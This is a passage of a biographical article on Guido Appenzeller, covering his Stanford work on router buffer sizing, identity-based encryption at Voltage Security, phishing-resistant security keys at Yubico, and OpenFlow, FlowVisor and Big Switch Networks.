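# Guido Appenzeller: A Career from Stanford Networking Research to Andreessen Horowitz

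## Career outline and doctoral research on router buffers

Guido Appenzeller is a computer scientist, company founder and investor. He works at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where he focuses on artificial intelligence and the hardware and software it runs on. He trained as a physicist, wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford University on the memory inside internet routers, co-founded two companies and held senior posts at three more. a16z's biography, *Guido Appenzeller*, lists the posts in order but dates only his return to Stanford.

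| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| Before Stanford | Diploma in physics, Karlsruhe |
| 2002 | Co-founder, later chief technology officer, of Voltage Security, an encryption company |
| 2005 | PhD in computer science, Stanford |
| 2008–2010 | Consulting assistant professor at Stanford and head of its Clean Slate Lab |
| 2010–2014 | Co-founder of Big Switch Networks, a network software company; chief executive until November 2013 |
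| 2014–2019 | VMware, a maker of data-centre software, finally as chief technology officer for cloud and networking |
| 2019–2021 | Chief product officer of Yubico, which makes hardware login keys |
| 2021 | Chief technology officer of Intel's Data Platforms Group |
| From 2022 | Partner at a16z, after a spell as special adviser |

The profiles disagree in small ways. Stanford University's list of the doctoral students of Nick McKeown, a networking researcher, places Appenzeller under 2005. In a biography for a conference talk, Appenzeller dated the founding of Voltage to 2002, three years before his degree. He led Big Switch for four years, according to RSA Conference's *Guido Appenzeller*, but that figure is slightly rounded up. Zonebourse's *Guido Appenzeller*, a market-data profile, gives 2010 as the founding year, and CRN's *VMware Hires Another Big Name Exec For NSX Software-Defined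 Networking Team* (2014) reports that he stepped down as chief executive in November 2013. Yubico (2019) announced his arrival in January of that year. He spent less than ten months at Intel, according to CRN's *Intel Data Center Exec Guido Appenzeller Leaves After Short Stint*. GOTOpia's *Guido Appenzeller*, a speaker page, describes him as an adviser to a16z after Intel, and The Org's *Guido Appenzeller* dates the partnership to October 2022. MIT Technology Review's *Guido Appenzeller* confirms that the magazine chose him for its 2004 list of young innovators, which his talk biography calls the TR100 and a16z calls the TR35.

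The earliest publications listed in the bibliography entry *Guido Appenzeller* are robotics and computer-vision papers from 1996 to 1998, including one on making maps for robots by watching people. Two networking papers followed in 1999.

### Routers, buffers and the old rule

Computers on the internet send data in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. A router receives packets on several links and forwards each one on the link that leads towards its destination. When packets for one link arrive faster than the link can carry them, the router holds the surplus in a memory called a buffer. If the buffer is full, the router drops new packets. A flow is the stream of packets on one connection between two computers, and an internet backbone link carries thousands of flows at once.

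The buffer size a link needs depends on TCP, the protocol that governs most flows. TCP limits how many unacknowledged packets a sender can have at once. This limit, called the window, grows by about one packet per round trip until a router drops a packet. The sender takes the loss as a sign of congestion, halves the window, and lets it grow again, so a plot of the window over time forms a sawtooth. A bigger buffer cannot prevent the loss, because the window grows until any buffer overflows. But a designer can prevent the buffer from running empty, which would leave the congested link idle.

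Take a single flow at its peak, with a window of W packets and a full buffer. The router drops a packet and the sender cuts its window to W/2. It now has twice as many packets outstanding as it may have, so it pauses until W/2 acknowledgements have come back. They come back at the speed of the link, C, so the pause lasts (W/2)/C. A full buffer of size B drains in B/C. The link therefore stays busy through the pause only if B is at least W/2. When the sender resumes, the buffer has just run empty and a packet needs only the bare round-trip time, RTT. The sending rate is then (W/2)/RTT, which must equal C if the link is to stay full. So W/2 equals RTT × C, and the buffer has to be

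B = RTT × C

This quantity, the bandwidth-delay product, is a link's data rate multiplied by the round-trip time of its traffic. Engineers usually traced the rule to a 1994 paper by Villamizar and Song, who had measured at most eight flows on a link of 40 megabits per second. In *Sizing Router Buffers (Redux)* (2019), McKeown, Appenzeller and Keslassy recall that when they began studying the question in 2002, they asked five well-known researchers why a router needed so much memory and got five different explanations.

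The rule required a lot of memory. A link of 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) with round trips of 250 milliseconds needs 2.5 gigabits of buffer, and a 40 Gb/s link needs 10 gigabits. At the time, SRAM, the fast kind of memory, came in chips of at most 36 megabits, so a 40 Gb/s card would have needed more than 300 of them. Ten chips of slower DRAM would have held the same data, but DRAM took about 50 nanoseconds to reach a random location, and the smallest packets could arrive every 8 nanoseconds. Manufacturers worked around this by using wide banks of memory chips in parallel, which consumed a lot of power.

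### Averaging over many flows

The derivation above holds for one flow, and for many flows that lose packets at the same moment, because their sawtooths then add up to one large sawtooth. In *Sizing Router Buffers* (2004), Appenzeller, Keslassy and McKeown examined flows that are out of step. At any moment, some windows are near their peaks and others are near their troughs, so their fluctuations largely cancel.

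They modelled each window as varying uniformly between two thirds and four thirds of its average, w. A uniform distribution has a standard deviation of its length divided by √12, which here comes to w/(3√3), or about 0.19w. All the windows together can cover at most the packets on the link and the packets in the buffer, so with n flows w is at most (RTT × C + B)/n. For independent quantities the standard deviation of a sum grows only with √n. The total number of outstanding packets therefore has a standard deviation of at most

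σ = (1/(3√3)) × (RTT × C + B)/√n

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities comes close to a normal distribution, so σ is enough to work out how often the total falls too low. The contents of the buffer are this total minus the packets in transit, a constant, so they have the same spread. A buffer of

B = RTT × C / √n

is about five standard deviations wide. For 10,000 flows the formula guarantees that the link is busy at least 98.99% of the time, and twice as much buffer raises the bound to 99.99997%.

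For the 10 Gb/s link with 250-millisecond round trips and 50,000 flows, √n is about 224, so the required buffer shrinks from 2.5 gigabits to about 11 megabits. A manufacturer could put a buffer of that size on the same chip that processes the packets.

Many flows are too short to reach the sawtooth phase. They send two packets, then four, then eight, and finish. Appenzeller and his co-authors treated these bursts as arrivals in a queue and found that the buffer they need depends on how heavily the link is loaded and how long the flows are, not on the link's speed or the number of flows. A fast backbone router therefore needs no more room for such bursts than a small local one. In a mix of traffic, the long flows determine the buffer size.

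Several people contributed to the idea. Appenzeller was the paper's first author and wrote his thesis, also titled *Sizing Router Buffers*, on the same subject. His co-authors were McKeown, who was his adviser, and Isaac Keslassy, another Stanford researcher. The paper's acknowledgements trace the central-limit argument to comments from Matthew Holliman, who was not an author.

### From simulation to a working backbone

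The three ran more than 15,000 simulations, each covering several minutes of traffic. On a simulated link of 155 megabits per second, the formula worked well when there were more than about 250 long flows. With fewer, the flows partly synchronized and needed more buffer. In the mixed-traffic simulations, short transfers finished sooner with the small buffer because their packets spent less time queueing.

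They used a Cisco GSR 12410 router for a physical test. McKeown had helped design that router family, the GSR 12000, in 1995, according to Stanford University's *Nick McKeown*. Joel Sommers and Paul Barford of the University of Wisconsin–Madison set up the network and ran the measurements. The old rule gave a buffer of 1,291 packets for the test link.

| Long flows | Buffer by the new rule (packets) | Link use predicted | Link use simulated | Link use measured |
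|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 200 | 91 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 74 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 400 | 64 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

The shortfall at 100 flows is what partial synchronisation would produce. With 400 flows even 32 packets kept the link 99.5% busy.

None of the tests used a commercial network with paying customers, and "Sizing Router Buffers" acknowledged that it would be hard to persuade an operator to remove 99% of its buffers. Some network engineers were receptive. In a 2004 post to an operators' mailing list, *"Sizing router buffers" paper*, Blaine Christian called buffering "rather evil in a core network", though he wanted vendors to supply enough of it to keep a congested link full.

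In March 2005, a team tested smaller buffers at Level 3, then a large backbone provider, whose links were badly congested. *Experimental Study of Router Buffer Sizing* (2008), by Beheshti, Ganjali and colleagues including McKeown but not Appenzeller, reports the trial. Three parallel 2.5 Gb/s links shared the same traffic, so the team could compare them side by side. One kept its default buffer of 190 milliseconds' worth of packets, about 60 megabytes. The team cut the buffers on the others to 10, 5, 2.5 and finally 1 millisecond. The new rule called for 2 to 6 milliseconds, assuming about 10,000 flows per link.

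Throughput did not fall measurably at any setting, although the links ran above 85% load for about four hours a day. The team saw no packet loss with buffers of 190, 10 or 5 milliseconds and only rare drops at 2.5. Drops became much more common about where the theory puts the limit, at 1 millisecond (roughly half the rule's value), and almost all of these occurred when load exceeded 90%.

The link with the 1-millisecond buffer unexpectedly carried slightly more traffic than the link with the 190-millisecond buffer. Beheshti and colleagues attributed this to uneven splitting of the traffic, because they saw the same imbalance with a 5-millisecond buffer, when neither link was dropping packets. In the 2019 retrospective, McKeown, Appenzeller and Keslassy say that uneven splitting does not explain the difference, and suspect that TCP works better with shorter delays. The earlier explanation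 has more evidence behind it, but nobody could swap the buffers to check because Level 3 added capacity straight after the trial.

A test on Internet2, the network that connects American universities, allowed finer control. On a link between Los Angeles and Houston with 150 flows, the old rule gave a buffer size of 648 kilobytes and the new one gave 56, while the measured requirement was 26.

### Recognition, and a slow welcome from internet providers

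In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM, where the paper had appeared, gave it a Test of Time award. The citation, reproduced by VMware Research, credits the paper with "theory and experiments to show much less buffering is needed". According to Princeton Computer Science's *Princeton Reseachers Honored at SIGCOMM 2015* (2015), it shared the award with a paper on separating a network's control from its switches, a subject Appenzeller had also worked on for years by then.

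Adoption was patchier, and few internet providers had run a public test. McKeown and colleagues cite Google's private backbone, whose buffers were at least 25 times smaller than the old rule would give, and Microsoft's, whose buffers were originally about a hundred times smaller. Neither company reported using the √n formula or published its number of flows, so these cases support small buffers in general but provide little evidence about the formula itself.

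The main worry about smaller buffers was that they drop more packets, and providers sign contracts that cap the share they may lose. "Sizing Router Buffers" accepts this but argues that providers achieve low loss by adding delay. A steady flow with a window of W packets loses about one packet in every (3/8)W², so a large window means few losses. Its sending rate is the window divided by the round-trip time. A huge buffer that stays full lengthens the round trip, which allows a larger window at the same sending rate. Losses fall, but no more data gets through and every packet waits longer.

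Another difficulty is the value of n, the number of flows. Researchers at the Hamilton Institute, measuring their own internet uplink, pointed out that it is hard to determine and constantly changes. Dhamdhere, Jiang and Dovrolis argued in 2005 that only flows limited by this link should count, since flows slowed elsewhere do not fill its buffer. An operator who counts every flow will make the buffer too small. McKeown and colleagues agree on both points, and expect the rule to hold where a large carrier can predict its flows at busy times. Dhamdhere and his co-authors also argued that capping losses requires a buffer proportional to n. McKeown and colleagues report this claim in their retrospective but do not answer it.

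The rule works much less well for access links, which connect customers to the backbone, because they carry few flows and the number varies widely. The 2004 paper recommended that equipment serving slow connections, such as a local internet provider's modem bank, keep a few packets' worth of buffer for each connection. In 2019 the authors thought that buffers that adjust their own size might suit access links.

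The authors say providers held back because they feared breaching those contracts, even in a brief experiment, and because of resistance from router makers who earned well from special machines with large buffers. They say a vice-president at one manufacturer offered to fund them to discredit their own results. This is the inventors' own account, and they add that they could have pressed the large providers harder to run tests.

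### Newer versions of TCP

The 2004 analysis assumed TCP Reno, which halves its window after a loss. Most computers have since moved to other versions of TCP, and Spang, Arslan and McKeown recalculated the buffer requirement for these in *Updating the Theory of Buffer Sizing* (2021). For a single flow, the requirement depends on how much the window shrinks. Cubic, the default in Linux, Android and macOS, reduces its window to about seven tenths. Just before the cut, the window equals the bandwidth-delay product plus the buffer, or RTT × C + B. Seven tenths of that must still fill the link, so B need only be 3/7 of the bandwidth-delay product. A quarter of the product is enough for BBR, which Google uses for YouTube, while Reno still needs all of it.

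The √n rule still holds when there are many flows, and it now has a stronger justification. Spang and colleagues measured 16 Reno flows and found that the windows did not follow the uniform distribution of the 2004 model. Their own proof does not assume this distribution. It requires that no flow's window differ from an equal share by more than some factor Δ, and that not too many flows cut their windows in the same round trip. The limit is roughly √n more flows than the number whose cuts are offset by growth in the others. Under the proof, the buffer must be at least Δ × RTT × C/√n, though the link needed less in their laboratory. An operator can check the second condition by counting the flows that lose packets together, which reduces the earlier difficulty with n, the number of flows.

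They also found that a buffer below the recommended size reduces link use only slightly. With 10,000 flows and Δ = 2, the link stays at least 98% busy however small the buffer. They analysed only link use, though, and note that buffer size can affect applications such as video in other ways.

The rule breaks down when flows react to congestion at the same time. In one experiment, the switch marked packets to signal congestion instead of dropping them. The queue overshot the threshold, many flows received marks in the same round trip and slowed down at once, and the buffer had to be much larger. The rule also breaks down when flows are very unequal, because halving one large window drains the queue as much as halving several small ones. If one flow takes nearly the whole link, the buffer must again hold a full bandwidth-delay product.

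## Proving identity with cryptography: Voltage Security and Yubico

Appenzeller helped found Voltage Security in 2002, while he was still working on his doctorate. The company's main product encrypted email, applying a recent mathematical result to an old problem with public-key encryption.

Public-key encryption gives each user a pair of linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it, so two people need not agree on a secret beforehand. However, before Alice can safely encrypt a message to Bob, she needs his public key and must know that it is his. If an eavesdropper passes her a different key, she will encrypt her message for the eavesdropper. Organisations usually deal with this through a public-key infrastructure, which Out-Law News described when reporting on Voltage. A registration authority checks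 who Bob is, a certificate authority issues a digital certificate containing his key, and a directory holds the certificate for senders to look up. This infrastructure takes work to run, and Alice still cannot send Bob an encrypted message if he has never created a key.

In 1984 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed identity-based encryption (IBE), in which a name, such as an email address, serves as the public key. *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing* (2003), by Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Franklin of the University of California at Davis, describes how for years nobody found a satisfactory way to do this. Some designs failed if users pooled their private keys, and others needed tamper-resistant hardware or a long calculation for every key. Boneh and Franklin first presented their own, practical scheme in 2001.

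### A student business plan

Appenzeller and two other Stanford students, Matt Pauker and Rishi Kacker, turned class research on the scheme into a business plan. It won first place among 60 entries in a Stanford competition, according to InformationWeek, and they incorporated the company in June 2002. They worked from a Stanford basement for the first few months. InformationWeek names only the three students as founders, but Converge Digest (2015) and a company announcement in SecurityInfoWatch, *Co-founder of Voltage Security Wins RSA Award*, also include Boneh. TIME reports that Appenzeller had earlier helped Sergey Brin and Larry Page edit Google's first business plan and passed up a chance to join them.

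Boneh and Franklin devised the mathematics, and the students turned it into a product. As chief technology officer, Appenzeller oversaw the extension of IBE to mobile devices, stored data and internet telephony, according to his biography for a 2005 conference talk. Patent Leaderboard lists him as an inventor on 34 Voltage patents, including "Identity-based encryption system" (2005), which he shares with Pauker and Kacker. He was also the contact for a patent disclosure to the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, covering its drafts on IBE. He returned to Stanford in 2008.

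### How the scheme works

Boneh and Franklin's scheme works with points on an elliptic curve. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third, so a point P has multiples, such as 3P = P + P + P. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but the scheme relies on the assumption that nobody can feasibly work out s from P and sP.

The other ingredient is a pairing, a function e that takes two points and returns an element of a second group, in which the operation is multiplication. It has the property

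e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

Multipliers inside the brackets come out as exponents, regardless of which point they came from. Boneh and Franklin chose the Weil pairing, which cryptographers had until then mostly used to attack elliptic-curve systems.

The scheme has five steps:

1. The key server picks a random number s, the master secret, and a point P. It publishes P and sP as public parameters and keeps s.
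2. Anyone can turn Bob's address into his public key with a hash function, which scrambles text into a value of a fixed kind. Here the value is a point, Q = H₁("bob@company.com"), and the same address always gives the same point.
3. Once Bob has proved who he is, the key server calculates his private key, d = sQ, and sends it to him.
4. To encrypt a message M, Alice picks a random number r and calculates e(Q, sP)^r. A second hash function, H₂, turns the result into a string of bits as long as M. She combines this mask with M by exclusive-or, an operation that undoes itself when repeated, and sends the masked message along with the point rP.
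5. Bob calculates e(d, rP), applies H₂ and removes the mask.

Bob's mask is the same as Alice's because

e(d, rP) = e(sQ, rP) = e(Q, P)^(sr) = e(Q, sP)^r

Alice computes this value from r, which she chose, and the published sP. Bob computes it from his private key sQ and the rP that came with the message. Neither of them knows s. An eavesdropper can see P, sP and rP and calculate Q, but has neither r nor sQ.

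Computing the value from those four points alone is called the bilinear Diffie-Hellman problem, which Boneh and Franklin assume is infeasible. They proved that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. The proof holds even if the attacker collects the private keys of any number of other users, so colleagues cannot combine their keys to read Bob's mail. But the proof assumes that the hash functions are perfectly random, and real ones are not.

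This basic version is still vulnerable to an attacker who can get other messages decrypted. In the full scheme, Alice derives r from the message and a random string, so Bob's software can recalculate r and reject any message an attacker has altered.

### One message from Alice to Bob

Appenzeller worked on the practical arrangements with Luther Martin of Voltage and Mark Schertler of Axway, a software company. Their *Identity-Based Encryption Architecture and Supporting Data Structures* (2009) describes a complete messaging system in which each organisation has two servers, one that hands out the public parameters and one that acts as the key server. The IETF published it as RFC 5408, an informational document, not an internet standard.

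Suppose Alice writes to bob@company.com. Her mail program fetches the company's public parameters from a known web address. It can then encrypt messages to anyone at the company without contacting a server again until the parameters expire. For each message, the program generates a random key, encrypts the text with that key using conventional encryption, and uses IBE only to encrypt the key.

Bob's program finds the address of the parameter server in the message, and that server gives it the address of the key server. Bob logs in and receives his private key over a secure connection. His program uses the key to recover the message key, then decrypts the text. This works even if Bob has never used the system before. In Voltage's product, SecureMail, the key server could check a company's staff against their existing Windows accounts, according to a security evaluation published by sec-certs.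 People outside the company could use a version that needed no installation. PERSI, Idaho's pension system for public employees, told its correspondents in *About Secure Email and Identity Based Encryption (IBE)* that they could read and answer its encrypted mail that way.

An organisation that uses IBE still needs certificates for its servers, but not one for every person. An attacker who gave Alice false parameters could read what she wrote, so her program has to check that it is connected to the real server. It does this with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which relies on certificates. Appenzeller and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends completely on TLS for this protection. IBE provides no signatures, so a company that wants proof of who wrote a message has to add another mechanism.

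### The power of the key server

The key server can calculate the private key for any address, so whoever controls it can read everyone's mail. Boneh and Franklin call this inherent in IBE email. With ordinary public-key encryption, users can create their own private keys and never share them. RFC 5408 recommends strong physical and operational protection for the servers, because a thief with the master secret could decrypt every message encrypted under it. It does not address dishonest administrators and assumes there are none.

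Many companies want this power anyway. If an employee loses a private key, the server can recalculate it, whereas other systems have to keep an archive of keys. A company can also let its mail filter obtain keys and scan encrypted messages for viruses. These are good reasons when an employer already has a right to see the mail. The objection also matters little when a bank runs the server and writes to its own customers, since the bank knows what it wrote. It is much more serious for private correspondence that the operator should not read.

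Boneh and Franklin's answer is to split the master secret. Each of n servers holds a share sᵢ, set up so that any t of them are enough. Bob asks t servers, each of which returns sᵢQ, and he adds up the replies with suitable weights λᵢ:

Σ λᵢsᵢQ = sQ

No server has s, and it takes at least t of them to calculate Bob's key. If each server also publishes sᵢP, Bob can detect a false reply by checking that e(sᵢQ, P) = e(Q, sᵢP). However, in RFC 5408 a single key server stores the master secret, so an organisation that followed it as written would not get this protection.

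Bob could also run his own key server. Nobody else could then read his mail, but Alice would need a certificate for his parameters, which brings back the original problem.

Revoking a key is also awkward, because Bob's private key follows from his address and the master secret. If someone steals Bob's key, the company cannot issue a new one without changing his address or replacing the master secret for everybody. Boneh and Franklin work around this by adding a date to the identity. Alice encrypts to "bob@company.com" plus the current year or day, and Bob must fetch a new private key for each period. When he leaves the company, the server stops issuing them. Alice needs nothing new, because her program already has the date. A stolen key still works until its period ends, and shorter periods require Bob to fetch keys more often.

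In the abstract for his talk *Identity-Based Encryption* (2005), Appenzeller made short-lived keys one of his main arguments for the technology. He also praised central control of keys, which the critics object to. He was more modest about security in general, and told TIME that Voltage could not protect a hospital's records from attackers willing to spend a million dollars to break in.

### Customers, other products and the sale to HP

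Voltage's announcements gave customer numbers and growth rates but not revenue in dollars. In August 2007, while Appenzeller was still there, the company reported more than 370 business customers, nearly a million licensed users of SecureMail, and revenue growth of nearly 80% in a year, according to Dark Reading's *Voltage Posts 80% Revenue Growth* (2007). It then raised $12 million in a round led by Trident Capital, according to siliconindia's *Voltage Security closes $12 Mn in Expansion Round Financing*.

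Two years later, after he had left, the company reported more than 780 business customers and over three million licensed users in a press release that ePayment News reproduced as *Voltage Security Bolts to Record Setting First Half* (2009). The later user count covers all its products, so it does not show that SecureMail tripled, and licensed users did not necessarily send encrypted mail. Some large organisations did use SecureMail, including the American bank Wells Fargo, which had deployed it for messages to its customers and suppliers.

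By then Voltage was selling much more than IBE. Its products included format-preserving encryption, which turns data into ciphertext of the same format so that an encrypted card number still fits the database field built for it, and tokenization, which replaces the number with a stand-in. The payment processor Heartland chose Voltage to help develop encryption for card payments. IBE was also at a disadvantage in government work. The company's encryption module had a mode restricted to cryptography that met a US federal standard, and Voltage Security's *Voltage IBE Cryptographic Module Security Policy* lists IBE only among the algorithms available outside that mode.

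HP announced in February 2015 that it would buy Voltage for an undisclosed sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *HP acquires Voltage Security in Big Data encryption push* (2015). Coverage of the deal focused on protecting databases and payments. SecurityWeek reported that Voltage served six of the largest US payment processors at the time. Email encryption was one of its several products. Appenzeller had left about seven years earlier, so the sale is weak evidence for the commercial value of his own work on IBE.

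### Yubico and logins that resist phishing

Appenzeller returned to cryptographic identity in 2019 as chief product officer of Yubico. The company makes the YubiKey, a small device that proves who is logging in to a website. Its main purpose is to stop phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake login page. Passwords and one-time codes work for anyone who has them, so the attacker can collect both on the fake page and immediately use them on the real site.

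A security key never gives the site a reusable secret. When Bob registers one with his bank, the device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public key. At each login, the bank sends a new random challenge. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address of the site the browser is visiting, producing a signature that anyone with the public key can check.

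Now suppose Bob is on a fake site. The attacker can request a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on, but Bob's device has no key for the fake site's address. Even if the device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it, as *WebAuthn Level 3* explains. This protection works even if Bob notices nothing suspicious. According to W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for such logins, the browser and device together restrict each key to its own site, and one site cannot find out whether Bob has keys for others.

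The protection fails if the bank also accepts a weaker login, since the attacker can ask for that instead. Yubico's *Creating the Unphishable Security Key* notes that Google changed its policy so that users could make security keys their only method. The best-known evidence that the keys work also comes from Google. It began requiring them for staff in early 2017, and by July 2018 none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing, according to Security Boulevard's *Google* (2018). The count is Google's own, has no comparison group, and would miss thefts that nobody noticed, but a clean record across so many accounts for more than a year is still impressive.

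All of that came before Appenzeller joined. Yubico and Google had created U2F, the first of these protocols from the FIDO industry group. The first version of the web standard appeared in March 2019, two months after he arrived, and the third in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026). His documented work was on products and how Yubico sold them.

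In February 2020 the company launched its first subscription, with Appenzeller as its spokesman. Businesses had previously bought YubiKeys one by one. Now those with at least 750 users could pay a fixed monthly fee per user, and Yubico would replace lost keys and supply newer models (Yubico, 2020). A companion service shipped keys directly to employees' homes. According to Yubico, the subscription started in the United States and Canada and reached resellers in Europe and Australia that September.

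That same month, Yubico released the YubiKey 5C NFC, a $55 key that worked through a USB-C port or wirelessly with phones. Appenzeller presented it as a device for people who no longer worked on a single computer. Yubico quotes him in the announcement but does not say who designed the key.

When he joined Yubico, he told the company that the short-term opportunity was to replace passwords as the main way to log in on the internet, with payments and secure messaging to follow. In March 2026, organisations were still trying to eliminate passwords, and Yubico (2026) was expanding YubiKey as a Service for them.

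## Controlling networks with software: OpenFlow, Big Switch, VMware and Intel

In 2008 Appenzeller left Voltage and returned to Stanford, where McKeown's group was looking for a way to run a whole network from a single program. The group developed a protocol called OpenFlow. Appenzeller helped turn it into a standard, then co-founded a company to sell products based on it.

The hardware in a network switch looks up each arriving packet in a table and sends it out of the right port. Software on a small processor in the same box fills in the table by exchanging messages with neighbouring switches. The manufacturer supplies both as a closed product. An administrator who wants to keep guests' laptops away from the office phones may have to configure dozens of switches one by one.

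Software-defined networking (SDN) leaves packet forwarding in the switch and moves the choice of routes to a controller, a program on an ordinary server. The controller keeps a map of the whole network, works out the routes and sends each switch the entries for its table. The administrator writes a policy once and can change how the network behaves without buying new switches. But the network then depends on the controller being fast enough and not failing.

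### From Casado's research to OpenFlow

Much of this work began with Martin Casado, a Stanford doctoral student. He had worked on nuclear weapons simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and, after the attacks of September 2001, studied how outsiders might break into networks that carried classified traffic. According to a16z, he noticed there that network equipment, unlike a computer, could not be programmed for uses its makers had not intended.

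According to lecture notes by Jain (2013), Casado and colleagues proposed a network with central control of security in 2006 and later extended it into a system called Ethane. Ethane's controller checked every new flow against rules such as a ban on phones communicating with laptops. *The First 10 Years of Software Defined Networking* (Shein, 2018) reports round figures that McKeown later gave at a conference panel. He said Casado had shown that one central processor could replace 2,000 in the switches and that about 10 people could run the network instead of 200. The early tests measured speed, and found that a controller on a cheap desktop PC could handle more than 10,000 new flows a second, enough for a large campus.

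That figure comes from *OpenFlow*, the 2008 paper in which McKeown, Anderson and colleagues proposed the protocol. They wanted researchers to be able to test new ideas on networks in everyday use. Most switches already had fast lookup tables for jobs such as firewalls. Every manufacturer's table was different, but many shared a set of functions. OpenFlow gave outside software access to those functions, and manufacturers could add it to existing hardware without revealing how their products worked.

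The work was part of McKeown's Clean Slate program, which asked how engineers would design the internet if they could start again. Google paid for a student after Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, heard about the program in May 2006. Cerf thought it "might be a very long term matter to bear fruit", according to *From Open Research to Open Flow* (Walz, 2012).

### One packet through an OpenFlow switch

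Version 1.0 of the protocol appears in the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification* (2009). Each entry in a switch's flow table has a pattern, a list of actions and a set of counters. The pattern can specify up to twelve properties of a packet, including the port it arrived on, its source and destination addresses, and the TCP port number, which usually shows what kind of traffic it is. An entry can leave any of these open. A small table might look like this:

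| Priority | Packets that match | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Any packet to TCP port 23 (Telnet, an old unencrypted login protocol) | None, so the switch drops it |
| 200 | Web traffic to 10.0.2.9 | Send out of port 3 |
| 100 | Anything that arrived on port 5 | Send out of port 7 |

Suppose a laptop on port 4, with the address 10.0.1.5, requests a web page from 10.0.2.7. The switch finds no matching entry. It stores the packet and sends the controller the first 128 bytes, along with a number that identifies the stored copy. The controller checks its policy, picks a route and sends a new entry to each switch along it. The entry for the laptop's switch might send web traffic from 10.0.1.5 to 10.0.2.7 out of port 6. The controller then tells that switch to release the stored packet.

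The remaining packets match the new entry and pass at full hardware speed, so only the first is delayed. The controller can avoid that delay by installing entries in advance. It can also have the switch delete an entry after a fixed time or a period without traffic. If the laptop had tried Telnet instead, the switch would have dropped the packet without contacting the controller.

### Appenzeller's part in OpenFlow

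Descriptions of Appenzeller's role in OpenFlow have credited him with more over time. Big Switch Networks (2011) said in its first funding announcement that he had headed the Clean Slate Lab at Stanford, "managed the OpenFlow standards effort" and led the team behind the reference implementation, a working example for others to build on. According to a biography from his VMware years, his team also developed the 1.0 standard. A conference biography describes him as one of OpenFlow's creators.

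Appenzeller was not one of the people who first proposed OpenFlow. The 2008 paper has eight authors from six universities, and neither he nor Casado is one of them, although the paper cites Casado's Ethane work as the inspiration for OpenFlow. An OpenFlow specification already existed when the paper came out.

Versions of the OpenFlow specification before 1.0 were drafts that carried the warning "Do not build a switch from this specification!" Version 1.0, dated 31 December 2009, was the first that the group expected manufacturers to support officially. Its credits name Brandon Heller of Stanford as maintainer and list 16 contributors, including Appenzeller, Casado and McKeown. The list is alphabetical, so its order doesn't show who led the work. The 2011 description fits this record best: Appenzeller managed the step from research proposal to usable standard, and many others shared in the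 technical work.

NetworkStatic's *The Birth of an SDN Unicorn* includes notes from the group's meetings between February and June 2010, which show what he argued for in the next version. One problem was that OpenFlow 1.0 gave the controller a single table. A router with 10,000 routes and 8 levels of service would need 80,000 entries, one for every combination. With one table for routes and another for service levels, it would need only 10,008. Switch chips often had several tables already, but their arrangement varied from model to model.

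Casado wanted to let controllers use these tables straight away, using each manufacturer's documentation as a guide. He expected programmers to learn from experience what a common design should look like. Appenzeller replied that this went against OpenFlow's independence from manufacturers, and suggested giving it another name. He feared that the group would end up with a vendor-specific protocol. He had already warned in March that a controller would be almost impossible to write if it had to handle every feature of every chip. Version 1.1 included multiple tables, according to a report for GENI, an American programme for network experiments.

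### Sharing a network with experiments

OpenFlow alone did not let several researchers experiment on the same network, because only one of them could control it at a time. *Can the Production Network Be the Testbed?* presented a solution, FlowVisor, in 2010. Rob Sherwood of Deutsche Telekom was the paper's first author, and Appenzeller was the fourth of seven.

FlowVisor is a program that sits between the switches and several controllers. It gives each controller a slice of the network, made up of certain flows and a share of the bandwidth, the switches' processor time and their table entries. FlowVisor acts as the switches' controller and presents each of the actual controllers with what looks like its own network.

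Suppose a researcher wants to test a way to spread web requests across several servers, and two colleagues, Doug and Eric, volunteer their web traffic. If the researcher's controller tries to install a rule for all traffic, FlowVisor replaces it with two narrower rules, one for Doug's web traffic and one for Eric's. If the controller tries to control Doug's email traffic, FlowVisor returns an error. The ordinary network still controls all other traffic.

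Packets that match an existing rule never pass through FlowVisor, so they are not delayed, but the first packet of a new flow is. Notifying the controller took about 12 milliseconds without FlowVisor, which added 16 milliseconds on average. Sherwood and colleagues accept that this could be too slow for web services in large data centres, and expect controllers there to install their rules in advance.

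To test whether slices could harm each other, the team let one slice flood a 1-gigabit-per-second link while another sent normal TCP traffic. Without protection, the TCP traffic got 1.2% of the link. With 70% of the link reserved for it, the TCP traffic got 64.2%.

The switches' small processors were harder to protect. One switch could handle 128 requests per second for traffic counts with little load, but was fully loaded at 256. FlowVisor could limit such requests. The most frequent failure in daily use came from rules that the forwarding hardware could not carry out. The switch handled packets matching those rules on its processor, which then became too busy to update any user's table.

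FlowVisor had run on the group's network at Stanford since June 2009, with more than 25 users, seven commercial switches, 30 wireless access points and four experiments. The users relied on this network for their daily email and web browsing. Six other universities installed FlowVisor on test networks. Researchers could not use FlowVisor to process packets in ways that OpenFlow did not support.

### Big Switch and its rival Nicira

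By the time the FlowVisor paper appeared, Appenzeller had moved to Big Switch Networks. His co-founder, Kyle Forster, had spent most of his career at Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment. eWeek dates the founding to March 2010, while *Big Switch Networks*, a Stanford business school case (Siegel and Rosenthal, 2016), dates it to late 2009. The name refers to the idea that one controller could make a group of switches behave like a single big one. Early in 2011, Stanford tested the company's controller on its production network.

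In April 2011, Index Ventures and Khosla Ventures led a $13.75 million investment in Big Switch. Redpoint Ventures led a second round of $25 million, which brought the total to $39 million, according to Converge Digest's *Big Switch Raises $25 Million for Open SDN* (2012).

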